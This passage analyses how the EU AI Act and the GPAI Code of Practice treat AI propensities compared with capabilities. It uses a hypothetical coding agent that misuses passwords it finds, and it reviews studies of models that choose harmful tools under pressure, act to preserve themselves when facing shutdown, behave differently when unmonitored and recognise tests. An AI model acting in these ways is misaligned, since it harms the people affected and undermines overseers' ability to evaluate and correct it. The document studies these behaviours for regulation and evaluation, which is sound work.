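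One of the 2026 amendments is closer to a propensity test, although it doesn't use the word and applies to AI systems rather than to general-purpose models as such. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. If a system is not intended for this purpose, its provider breaks the ban only if the system lacks adequate safeguards and such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification.

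The regulation's preamble states that the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical capability to generate images. It also describes safeguards as adequate if they prevent the banned material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Suppose one image generator produces this material in response to ordinary requests, while another does so only after an expert has retrained it. Both are capable of producing it in the broad sense that evaluators use, but only the first is likely to break the rule. EU legislators can therefore write a binding rule that depends on what a system is likely to do, though they haven't done so for systemic risk.

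### What signing the Code changes

Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the Act binds every provider of a model with systemic risk. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the article's four duties: to evaluate the model, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to track and report serious incidents, and to keep the model secure. These duties depend on the risk, whatever its source, so a provider that knows its model tends to take dangerous actions can't ignore this, even if the model came under the rules because of its capabilities.

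Article 56 provides for codes of practice that explain how to meet such duties. On 1 August 2025 the Commission published an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* promises that signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance in other ways.

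CSET went further and wrote that signatories would have a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would assume a company following the Code complies with the Act. But the preamble to the 2026 amendments states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The EU also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act. Instead, the Commission assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result, and providers can rely on a code that passes. A signatory that reports a propensity as the Code requires therefore has good evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still find that the signatory did too little about the risk.

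Companies that don't sign the code of practice have to show compliance another way. Under Commission guidelines, they can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. When Christoph wrote in May 2026, Meta was the most prominent company that had not.

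The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. The law firm note *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (Wilson Sonsini, 2026) confirms that the amendments postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but left this date unchanged. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

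Christoph describes three powers of the AI Office, from least to most severe. It can demand documents under Article 91, evaluate a model under Article 92, and require measures under Article 93, up to withdrawing the model from the market. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) calls "technical compliance dialogues" the AI Office's first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases in which the dialogues are not enough.

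The rules for the Commission's own evaluations suit propensity tests at least as well as capability tests. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can request the same access to a model that the provider's employees have. It can ask to inspect and modify the system's state while the model is running, which would let its experts change one condition at a time and see how the model's behaviour responds. It can also require the provider to switch off logging of the tests, so that the provider doesn't learn which situations the Commission uses.

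A provider breaks the Act by failing in a duty, for instance by not assessing a risk that a test reveals. The test result alone is not a breach and can't lead to a fine, whether it shows that a model can write malicious software or that it lies in 3% of conversations. Even when there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings only if it also finds that the provider appears to have infringed the Act. It can reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risks change significantly, whether through a change in capability or in propensity.

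### The clauses compared

The table compares the effects of the two kinds of finding, using the Act and the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code. All the clauses after Article 51 are from the Code.

| Clause | Capability finding | Propensity finding |
|---|---|---|
| Article 51 of the AI Act: which models the rules cover | Can bring a model under the rules | Can't do so by itself |
| Appendix 1.2.1: which risks are systemic | The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities | Can be a source of the risk but doesn't meet this condition |
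| Measure 3.2: testing | Covered | Covered |
| Measure 3.4: estimating risk | Can affect both the probability and the severity of harm | Mainly affects the probability |
| Measure 3.5: monitoring after release | Covered | Covered |
| Measure 4.1: risk tiers | Tiers must use capabilities | Tiers may also use propensities |
| Measure 4.1: deciding whether a risk is acceptable | Signatory must take it into account | Signatory must take it into account |
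| Commitment 6: exemption from security measures | Decides whether the model is exempt | Has no effect |
| Appendix 2.2: treating a model as similarly safe to an earlier one | Signatory must run benchmarks, and a higher score normally rules this out | Only known differences that could foreseeably raise the risk count |
| Measures 7.1 and 7.3: contents of the Model Report | Signatory describes current capabilities and how future models may differ | Same |
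| Measure 7.6: updating the Model Report | A material change can require an update | Same |
| Measure 1.3: reviewing the Framework | A material change can require a review | Same |

The clauses on gathering and reporting information treat propensity and capability equally. Those that treat them differently mostly set limits or grant exemptions, and a company needs to know in advance whether its model is within the limit or qualifies for the exemption. Capability is convenient for this purpose because companies can compare two models' scores on the same benchmark.

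Even where the table shows equal treatment, Measure 3.2 gives signatories some choice about what to test. They have to evaluate a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", so the Code doesn't clearly require a separate propensity test for every risk. But the tests must be appropriate to the risk. If a risk depends on what the model does without being instructed to, a signatory that tested only capabilities would find it hard to show that its tests were appropriate.

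Appendix 2.2 lets a signatory treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full assessment, but it requires different evidence for capabilities and propensities. For capabilities, the signatory has to run both general and risk-specific benchmarks, and the new model must not score higher by more than a negligible margin. The signatory may disregard a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk. For propensities, it is enough that there are "no known differences" that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, so a company that never measured its new model's propensities may meet this condition.

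The Code only partly closes this loophole. A signatory must have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased, and must allow a wide safety margin for uncertainty, including measurement errors. Customer reports that a model had begun to ignore instructions would probably count as reasonable grounds. But unlike with capabilities, the Code lists no test of behaviour that the signatory must run first.

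For a model with this status, the signatory doesn't have to arrange evaluations by independent outsiders, give them free access to the model after release, or publish a summary of its Model Report. If the status covers every identified risk, the signatory is also excused from six-monthly updates. An undetected change in propensity could therefore reduce the outside scrutiny that might have revealed it.

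### Two updated models

In a hypothetical example, a signatory sells two coding agents, A and B. Both already fall under the systemic-risk rules and have passed a full assessment. Each succeeds in 30% of simulated break-ins when evaluators tell it to attack a company network. In ordinary work, each takes an unauthorised action in 0.1% of tasks, such as using a password it happened to find in a file.

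The company then prepares an update for each agent. Agent A's success rate in the simulated break-ins rises to 60%, and its behaviour in ordinary work does not change. Agent B becomes no better at hacking, but its rate of unauthorised actions rises to 2%.

The updates don't change either agent's legal category. If the agents had not already been covered, A's new skill could have counted towards classification, but B's behaviour could not. When identifying risks, the company has to consider the same four for both agents, including cyber offence and loss of control, because the Code specifies them for every covered model. A's new skill matters most for cyber offence, and B's behaviour for loss of control.

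**Testing and estimation.** Measure 3.2 covers both changes. Measure 3.4 then requires the company to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each risk. The invented figures below show how the two updates affect the result. Suppose each agent carries out a million tasks a year, and one unauthorised action in 1,000 leads to a serious breach of someone else's system. A's greater skill doubles that share to two in 1,000. Suppose also that criminals use each agent for 100 attacks a year and succeed as often as the evaluators did.

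| Expected serious breaches a year | Before the update | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started by the agent without authorisation | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Started by criminals using the agent | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Total | 31 | 62 | 50 |

Agent B's figure in the first row is 1,000,000 × 2% × 1/1,000 = 20. Agent A has the higher total, so a company that looked only at the total would rank it as more dangerous. But Measure 4.1 requires each identified risk to be acceptable, as well as the overall risk. The company therefore has to justify the twentyfold increase in breaches that B starts itself, and can't dismiss it by pointing out that criminals cause more breaches. The Code also allows estimates in words, so a company that had rated loss of control as "unlikely" might have to change that rating for B.

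Suppose the company's Framework sets its next tier for cyber offence at a 50% success rate. Model A crosses that threshold, so the company has to apply the safeguards its Framework describes for that tier. Model B stays below it and would move to a higher tier only if the company had chosen to include propensities in its tiers, for instance with a 1% limit on unauthorised actions. The Code allows such a limit but doesn't require one, and companies differ in whether their frameworks use propensities this way.

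Staying within a capability tier isn't enough to justify releasing B. The company has to justify how its use of tiers ensures that each risk is acceptable, and it must consider its test results and estimates when deciding. It also has to add a safety margin for changes and uncertainties in the sources of risk. The Code gives improved capabilities as an example of such a change, but it also lists propensities as a source of risk. If the company can't show that B's risk is acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to hold back, restrict or withdraw the agent, or to make it safer before proceeding. The same applies to A.

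The safeguards would probably differ. For A, the company might limit access to vetted customers, because the main worry is who uses the new skill. For B, it might clean the training data and train the agent to stop when it lacks permission. Measure 5.1 mentions filtering out data that could cause "undesirable model propensities".

Commitment 6, on security, requires signatories to protect models against theft and unauthorised release. It exempts a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. Suppose a downloadable model succeeds in 40% of the simulated break-ins and is better than both agents at everything else. Both agents were exempt before the updates. Agent A may now lose its exemption because it is better at hacking than the downloadable model, but B keeps its exemption however badly it behaves.

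The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little by stealing a model that is weaker than a free one, but less sense for what a model might do itself. The commitment from which B is exempt includes isolating a model so that it can't copy itself to another computer. The company might still have to isolate B as a safety measure under Commitment 5, which has no such exemption. But no clause there specifically requires isolation, so the company would have to conclude from its own risk assessment that isolation was needed.

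**Comparison with the earlier version.** For cyber offence, A can't be "similarly safe" to its earlier version, because its score has doubled. For loss of control, B passes the benchmark comparison but fails because its behaviour is known to have changed. If the company hadn't measured that behaviour, it might have missed the change and applied the exemptions. A difference this large doesn't take much testing to find, since in 1,000 ordinary tasks the earlier version would take about one unauthorised action and the updated version about 20.

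Both changes are material, so the company has to repeat the full risk assessment and update its Model Report if its earlier justification no longer holds. It has to finish this work before releasing the updates because both are deliberate changes. If it had discovered B's new behaviour only after release, it would have had a "reasonable amount of time" from when it became aware. In both cases, the AI Office must have access to the updated report within five business days of the company's final approval.

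The changes may also require a review of the company's whole Framework under Measure 1.3. The company could prepare for such cases through Measure 7.2, which requires it to list the foreseeable conditions under which its safety justification would fail. If it had listed "unauthorised actions in more than 0.5% of tasks", B's new rate would have been a clear reason for an update. The Code doesn't require a numerical condition, but adding one would give a propensity finding a definite consequence even without a propensity tier.

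### How much weight propensity has

There is a good case that propensity is legally secondary, because the definition of systemic risk, the classification test, the compulsory part of the tiers and the security exemption are all based on capabilities. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code called the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of systemic risk. They wanted the Commission to state that the obligations apply only to risks specific to those capabilities. They had drafted the chapter on the assumption that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

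CSET likewise describes the risk tiers as measurable and "based on model capabilities", without mentioning that they may also include propensities. It does include propensities when describing how signatories identify risks, with a tendency to hallucinate as the example. A company that read the Code this way would test and report its model's tendencies but base its main decisions on capability thresholds.

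The case for giving propensity more weight starts from the Act's definition of risk, which is based on the probability and severity of harm. Under the Code, this definition also guides the interpretation of the appendix on systemic risks when in doubt. For harm that a model causes on its own initiative, the probability depends on how often the model acts that way. Propensity therefore affects the risk estimate under Measure 3.4, which feeds into the decision under Measure 4.1, so a bad enough propensity result can stop a release even if the model's capabilities haven't changed.

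Much of the disagreement is about what it means for a risk to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. On a strict interpretation, the capabilities themselves must create the danger. The risk from Agent B's update would then be hard to include, because the update didn't change B's skills and much weaker software can also misuse a password. On a broader interpretation, the harm only has to be impossible, or smaller in scale, without such capabilities. B meets this condition because it can turn a password it finds into a serious breach, which a weaker agent usually could not do.

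The broader interpretation fits the Code better. The Code's entry on loss of control names misalignment, deception and power-seeking as possible origins of the risk, and a model can become more prone to all three without gaining any new capabilities. Naming them would serve little purpose if only new capabilities could increase a systemic risk. The Code also lists propensities as sources of systemic risk and requires updates when they change materially, which would be odd if such changes could never affect whether a risk is acceptable.

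The two positions can largely be reconciled, because each is strongest at a different stage. Capability determines which models the rules cover and limits which risks count as systemic. After that, a propensity finding can be decisive. This is an inference from how the clauses fit together, since neither the Act nor the Code states a general rule for weighing capability against propensity.

By the same inference, tiers based only on capabilities are enough when a model is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tries. Its propensities then hardly matter, and a capability tier can justify its release. A company can't make that argument for agent B, which succeeds in 30% of break-ins when told to try. The company has to rely on outside controls, on evidence that the agent seldom misbehaves, or both. Its Framework should therefore explain how evidence about behaviour affects the release decision,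 even if the tiers don't include that evidence.

The AI Office could make this clearer without changing the law. The Code requires signatories to interpret it in accordance with the Office's guidance, and the chairs recommended that the Office issue such guidance continuously. The Office could, for example, state that it expects the tiers for loss of control to include a measure of propensity. It would find it harder to require one for every risk, because the Code makes such measures optional. It could still reject a capability-only tier that did not show that a particular risk was acceptable.

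### Whether a low propensity can excuse a high capability

A provider might argue that its model is highly capable but so well behaved that the strictest rules shouldn't apply. It can first do so when it notifies the Commission that the model meets the threshold. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) explains that the provider may then argue that the model's "specific characteristics" mean it poses no systemic risk despite its high capabilities. The Commission decides whether the arguments are sufficiently substantiated.

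A low propensity to cause harm is a characteristic of a model in the ordinary sense of the word, so the wording doesn't exclude an argument based on it. But that argument fits poorly with the rest of the Act. According to recital 111, a model should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities, and Article 51 treats those capabilities as sufficient. The provider would also have to show that the model behaves well in uses that don't exist yet and after customers have modified it. An argument that the model is less capable than its training computation suggests would be more likely to succeed.

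A provider can also ask the Commission to reconsider a designation. If the Commission keeps it in place, the provider must wait at least six months before asking again, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act. The criteria in Annex XIII don't include behaviour, so evidence that the model behaved well during those months would be of limited use.

Good behaviour matters more when the company itself decides whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose agent A's rate of unauthorised actions had fallen from 0.1% to 0.01% while its hacking skill doubled. With the invented figures, it would then start 1,000,000 × 0.01% × 2/1,000 = 0.2 serious breaches a year, compared with 1 before the update. The company could reasonably argue that the risk from the agent's own actions had fallen, but it would need to check that the remaining breaches had not become more severe, because a more skilled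 agent can do more damage each time.

The same change would not prevent the 60 breaches by criminals, because they tell the agent what to do. Another propensity, the tendency to refuse harmful requests, could reduce that number. If A refused nine out of ten such requests and the criminals gave up when it did, they would succeed in 6 attacks instead of 60. But many would reword the request or try to remove the agent's safety training. The Code therefore requires safeguards to be sufficiently robust against deliberate attempts to defeat them, and the Model Report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model "fully elicited". A low rate of compliance with straightforward test requests would be weak evidence on its own.

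Under some clauses, good behaviour can't offset a model's capabilities. A model that meets the threshold for a tier defined only by capability reaches that tier however well it behaves, although the company may consider its behaviour when choosing safeguards. A model that scores materially higher than an earlier one can't qualify as "similarly safe" on the grounds that its behaviour has improved. A highly capable model needs protection from theft even if it never misbehaves, because a thief could retrain it.

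These limits resemble Shevlane and colleagues' rule that good behaviour doesn't lower the danger classification of a highly capable model. The rule is a sensible precaution as long as companies can measure capabilities more reliably than propensities. It also means that, under EU law, a company gains less from strong evidence of good behaviour than it loses from evidence of bad behaviour. A low propensity for bad behaviour can help justify releasing a model that the rules cover but is unlikely to exempt it from them, whereas a high propensity can be enough to stop the release.

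## Whether the propensities in the Code can be measured

Signatories can measure a few of the Code's ten propensities, mainly discriminatory bias and the tendency to hallucinate. For most of the others, including power-seeking and collusion, researchers have either no established test or tests whose results may not hold in ordinary use. This weakens the duty to assess propensities, because a signatory can run every test it has and still learn little about how its model will behave.

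### What the usual benchmarks cover

AI companies usually report a new model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities and propensities that the Code lists, to find out how much these scores reveal about the risks in the Code.

The researchers chose five benchmarks by searching the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google for commonly used ones, leaving out those that test only coding or mathematics. The largest is MMLU, with 115,700 exam-style questions in 57 subjects, followed by BBQ, with 58,492 questions that test for social bias. The other three are CommonsenseQA, Big Bench Hard and TruthfulQA, which has 790 questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. The researchers added a sixth, Humanity's Last Exam,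 which has 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, to see whether a newer benchmark did better.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each question with the capabilities and propensities it tested. A question could have several labels. To check the labels, experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. Gemini agreed with the experts more often than did the two other models the researchers tried. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

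| Item | Kind | Questions | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Propensity | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | Propensity | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Lack of performance reliability | Propensity | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Processing text, images and other formats | Capability | 9,502 | 7.9% |
| Harmful use of capabilities | Propensity | 1,857 | 12.4% |
| Lawlessness | Propensity | 1,353 | 0.8% |
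| Long-horizon planning | Capability | 851 | 3.0% |
| Misalignment with human intent or values | Propensity | 813 | 0.2% |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | Capability | 642 | 0.9% |
| Controlling physical systems | Capability | 277 | 0.2% |
| Using tools | Capability | 191 | 0.1% |
| Learning new tasks | Capability | 169 | 0.1% |
| Offensive hacking | Capability | 31 | Below 0.1% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Capability | 17 | Below 0.1% |
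| Goal-pursuing, harmful resistance, power-seeking | Propensity | 15 | 0.1% |
| Self-reasoning | Capability | 11 | 0.2% |
| Autonomy | Capability | 5 | Below 0.1% |
| Evading human oversight | Capability | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | Capability | 0 | 0% |
| Automating AI research | Capability | 0 | 0% |
| Collusion with other AI systems | Propensity | 0 | 0% |
| Mis-coordination with other AI systems | Propensity | 0 | 0% |

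The last column averages the percentages for the six benchmarks, so that MMLU doesn't dominate because of its size. The shares add up to more than 100% because many questions have several labels. The paper's breakdown by benchmark gives different totals for some propensities, but the differences are too small to matter here.

This scheme has 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, while the final Code has 14 and 10. Prandi and colleagues don't name the version they used, but their wording suggests it was the third draft, from March 2025. They list misalignment with human intent "or" values, only "harmful" resistance, and the capability to evade human oversight, all of which the drafters introduced in March. Using the final Code would divide the 813 questions on misalignment between two items and add one capability to look for, causing persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights.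 Neither change would fill the gaps at the bottom of the table.

The instructions to Gemini probably affected the results more than the choice of draft. For example, they described lawlessness as disregarding "legal/ethical constraints" and left out the Code's standard of reasonable regard for legal duties.

The paper's main conclusion is that benchmarks concentrate on propensities and neglect capabilities. This conclusion depends heavily on how the researchers counted hallucination. About 83% of the questions with that label come from MMLU, where they treated any wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. As they acknowledge, this confuses a lack of knowledge with making things up. Evaluators would say most of these questions test capability. The bias figures are more convincing, because 96% of the bias questions come from BBQ, which was built to test whether a model falls back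 on stereotypes in ambiguous situations.

The label for harmful use of capabilities looks unreliable. Gemini gave it to 1,852 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and to none from the other five benchmarks. It gave the hallucination label to exactly the same number of questions from that exam. The exam includes a puzzle about pushing boulders around a grid, and it is hard to see how three-quarters of its questions could test whether a model does harm. The experts' check was unlikely to reveal the problem, since only 30 of their 597 questions came from this exam. Their sample probably also contained no questions on power-seeking, so it can't be used to confirm that Gemini recognises them.

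The zeros for collusion and mis-coordination are easier to trust, because all six benchmarks test one model at a time on separate questions, so it has no partner to collude with. A signatory can't meet its duty by reporting the usual scores. It may have other evidence, though, since the study leaves out the specialised and often confidential tests that outside evaluators run for companies.

### Modelling too little and too much

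Even well-chosen questions yield only a percentage, which depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* proposes a way to separate the two. It builds on item response theory, a set of statistical models that psychologists and educational testers use to estimate ability from exam answers. In the ordinary version, the probability of a correct answer is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

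Here θ is the ability of the person or AI model, b is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how sharply the probability of success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty. The probability always rises with ability. It is 50% when ability equals difficulty. With a = 1, it is 73% when ability is one unit higher than difficulty and 95% when it is three units higher.

A propensity can cause failure in both directions. An overcautious assistant withholds answers that it knows, and an overconfident one makes them up. The researchers therefore gave each question a lower limit, b_l, and an upper limit, b_u, and multiplied two logistic curves:

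P(success) = A × σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ)).

Now θ is the model's propensity. One curve lowers the probability of success when θ is below the interval, and the other when θ is above it. The corrections a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1/σ(a′r)², where r is half the width of the interval, make the probability 100% at the middle of the interval and roughly 50% at its limits. Removing the upper limit turns the formula back into the ordinary one, so a capability is the special case in which θ can't be too high.

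One of the test questions offers a choice between a red car that does 19.2 miles per gallon, a blue one that does 14.9 and a yellow one that does 21.2. On a scale from −3 (an absolute preference for blue) to +3 (an absolute preference for red), a model should choose the yellow car if its propensity lies between −2 and +2. Then r = 2, and with a = 1 the corrections are a′ ≈ 1.65 and A ≈ 1.08. The researchers estimated a propensity of 1.28 for Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, when they gave it no instruction about colour. Its probability of choosing the yellow car is

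P = 1.08 × σ(1.65 × 3.28) × σ(1.65 × 0.72) ≈ 1.08 × 0.996 × 0.766 ≈ 0.82.

When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4o to prefer red absolutely, its estimated propensity was 2.85, which lowers the probability to 0.21. In practice, they work backwards from the known intervals and answers to find the value of θ that fits them best.

To test the method, they instructed twelve models to adopt seven levels of each of four tendencies: preferring red or blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and "ultracrepidarianism" (giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge). The correlation between the instructed levels and the method's estimates was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency. All twelve models reached 0.9 on colour, but only four did on introversion, where the lowest correlation was 0.12. A low correlation could mean that a model resisted the instruction or that the questions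 measure introversion badly, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

The high correlations show that the estimates respond to instructions about the tendency that the questions test. This is a useful minimum, but a regulator wants to know about unrequested tendencies that a model acquired in training, which are much harder to detect than an instruction to prefer red.

The researchers also trained a separate program to predict which questions a model would answer correctly, first using only the capabilities that each question demands and then adding the propensity intervals. The program's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text supplied, adding the interval for ultracrepidarianism raised the average score from 0.676 to 0.694.

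They repeated the comparison on six benchmarks that were not built around a propensity. Adding propensities improved predictions by 0.019 on benchmarks that the program had not seen in training. On familiar benchmarks the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. These are small improvements in predicting correct answers, and they don't directly measure harmful behaviour. Still, the larger gain came on unfamiliar benchmarks, where a simple average is least reliable.

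### A battery of 28 tendencies

Ultracrepidarianism is the only one of the four tendencies in that experiment that resembles an item in the Code. Romero and colleagues cite the Code as a reason to study propensities, and they extend the method to a battery of 28 constructs, most of them from psychology. The table pairs each item in the Code with the most similar of these constructs.

| Item in the Code | Nearest construct in the battery | Main difference |
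|---|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent | None | |
| Misalignment with human values | Universalism, benevolence | Doesn't refer to fundamental rights |
| Harmful use of capabilities | Machiavellianism, psychopathy | Personality traits, not harmful acts |
| Hallucination, misinformation, obscuring sources | Ultracrepidarianism | Doesn't cover obscuring sources |
| Discriminatory bias | None | |
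| Lack of performance reliability | Conscientiousness | Working style, not consistent results |
| Lawlessness | Conformity | Social expectations, not legal duties |
| Goal-pursuing, harmful resistance, power-seeking | Need for achievement, need for power, power as a value | Nothing on resistance to goal modification |
| Collusion | Cooperativeness | Covers harmless teamwork as well |
| Mis-coordination | Cooperativeness, competitiveness | Describes one agent, not the pair |

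The matches are best for hallucination and power-seeking. An interval can be useful for cooperativeness because both too little and too much can do harm. At the lowest level, an AI system managing a power grid refuses to share capacity with its neighbour during a surge, and its own sector is destroyed. At higher levels, a system takes on so much of a partner's work that its own task suffers. An interval could also suit resistance to goal modification, since some resistance is desirable, but the battery has no questions on this.

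GPT-4o wrote the battery's 8,376 multiple-choice questions, each with an intended interval on the scale from −3 to +3. A newer model, GPT-5.1, then assigned each question an interval without seeing the intended one. It gave the same interval for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. An error of one level is fairly large on a seven-level scale. Because both models worked from the same written descriptions, even perfect agreement would not show that the descriptions were right. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent standard of correctness, and they haven't yet used the battery to estimate any AI system's propensities.

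### What questionnaires leave out

The battery describes hypothetical situations and offers fixed answers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers reveal little about agents, meaning models that use tools and act over many steps. Anyone who infers an agent's safety from a questionnaire has to assume that the model's answers also hold for the agent built on it, and that behaviour in the situations described generalises to other situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young mainly dispute the first assumption.

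In their example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its company will retire it tomorrow and that it has a chance to copy itself secretly, and must answer whether it will do so. Instead of this summary, an agent in the same position would see colleagues arranging lunch, a document on fire safety, some files, and an email about tomorrow's software update. It would have to work out that the update meant its replacement and that it could copy its files. The agent can also combine many small actions, learn from the results, and use memory and planning tools that the bare model lacks.

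The evidence that these differences matter is of mixed quality. Some of it concerns capability. For example, tools and planning aids make models much better at certain tasks, but this doesn't show that models become more or less inclined to do harm. Evidence that models answer differently after trivial changes in wording is more relevant, because contradictory answers about the same situation can't all be accurate predictions. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but carried them out when acting as agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary and say it is an open question whether answers carry over.

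Their argument is weakest where the harm is in the text itself. If a company sells a chatbot that answers medical questions, a good set of medical questions closely resembles the real task, and the same is true for some kinds of bias. They accept that questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks in chats. For power-seeking or lawlessness in an agent that can send payments and delete files, they would require tests in realistic environments with genuine opportunities to misbehave.

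They also suggest checking the tests by training a model to have a known dangerous tendency and seeing whether the test detects it. If it doesn't, a clean result for another model is weak evidence that the other model lacks the tendency. This would be a stricter check than the instructions about red and blue cars, because the tendency would come from training instead of from an instruction at the start of the test.

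### Choices under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gives models tools and records which ones they use. It defines propensity as the likelihood that a model will pursue harmful actions "if empowered", so it supplies simulated versions of dangerous capabilities that the model might not have. Its 979 scenarios cover hacking, biological security, chemical security and self-proliferation, in which a model copies, modifies or deploys itself without human oversight.

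Each scenario gives the agent a task and two tools that are supposed to achieve the same result. The instructions include a warning about the harmful tool and the damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error message attributing the failure to the tool's own system. Meanwhile, the researchers increase the pressure on the agent. They use six kinds, concerning time, money, scarce resources, power, self-preservation and awareness of evaluation, which makes 979 × 6 = 5,874 tasks.

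Under pressure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool most often, 79.0% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 chose it least often. All the models chose it more often under high pressure than under none, though some were much more resistant than others. General ability had little to do with the results. The models date from 2025, so the rates don't describe current ones.

The tools' names also had a large effect. OpenAI's o4-mini chose harmful tools in 15.8% of cases when their names made the danger obvious. The rate rose to 59.3% when the researchers gave the tools harmless-sounding names but left their functions and warnings unchanged. The model seems to have relied more on alarming words than on the stated consequences. A company that had tested only the alarming names would have greatly underestimated how often the model chose harmful tools.

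This behaviour counts as a propensity in both the Code's broad sense and evaluators' stricter one, since the agent could have stopped and reported that the safe tool didn't work. But the safe tool never works, so the agent can avoid the harmful one only by leaving the task unfinished. The score therefore partly reflects how persistently the agent pursues its task, which is relevant to risk but different from a general inclination to do harm.

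The rate also applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose that in real use an agent finds its safe tool broken, a forbidden one available and its user pressing for results in 1 task out of 10,000. If it chose the forbidden tool in 79% of those cases, a million tasks would produce

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.79 = 79 events.

If such situations were ten times as common, there would be 790. The benchmark gives the 79% but not the 1 in 10,000, which a signatory would have to estimate from records of actual use.

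The most useful result for a regulator is how the rate changes as pressure increases. Voudouris and colleagues recommended measuring a propensity by varying incentives, and the test by Sehwag and colleagues comes closer to this than most earlier tests. Its overall score combines results from many levels of pressure and so doesn't show this change. A signatory would have to report the results for each level separately.

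### When a model recognises the test

Agent tests avoid some of the problems of questionnaires, but their scenarios are still artificial. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined how far this limits the evidence on loss of control, one of the four risks that every signatory has to assess. They selected 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as self-preservation and strategic deception. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the intended property, covered all of it, and produced results that would hold outside the experiment.

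The researchers judged six of the eight properties "weakly plausible", a rating that describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the risk. The evidence on autonomous replication was contradictory, and the evidence on situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, pointed weakly against it. Because some studies covered several properties, there were 25 ratings in all. None of the 25 was "reasonable" for validity outside the experiment. The researchers advised caution in 24 cases and found the evidence insufficient in one.

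In one study of self-preservation, 16 models faced shutdown in scenarios where they could protect their goals only by doing something harmful. The models may have treated this as a puzzle with one solution. In another study, a model behaved differently when it believed nobody was monitoring it, but the effect shrank considerably when the researchers removed explicit information about the threat to its values.

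Uuk and colleagues concentrated on capabilities, partly because they found little research on propensities. But capabilities and propensities are hard to separate in several of the properties they reviewed. For instance, exploiting a flaw in a scoring system requires skill, but a study of how often models do it without being told to also measures propensity. They chose influential studies, which are more likely to report striking behaviour, and still found no strong evidence. The studies cover models up to mid-2025, so the ratings may understate what current models do.

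A model's ability to recognise tests is a particular problem for propensity results. In a capability test, success still shows that the model has the capability, even if it recognised the test. The danger is that the model deliberately performs badly, which evaluators can try to overcome with further training or better instructions. In a propensity test, the model may behave well because it recognised the test, so a reassuring result doesn't show how it would behave elsewhere. Stronger elicitation is less help here, because it can create the behaviour that the evaluator wants to measure.

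A simple calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a model takes a forbidden action in 1% of tasks when it believes they are real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the test runs, the evaluator will observe a rate of

(1 − 0.9) × 1% = 0.1%.

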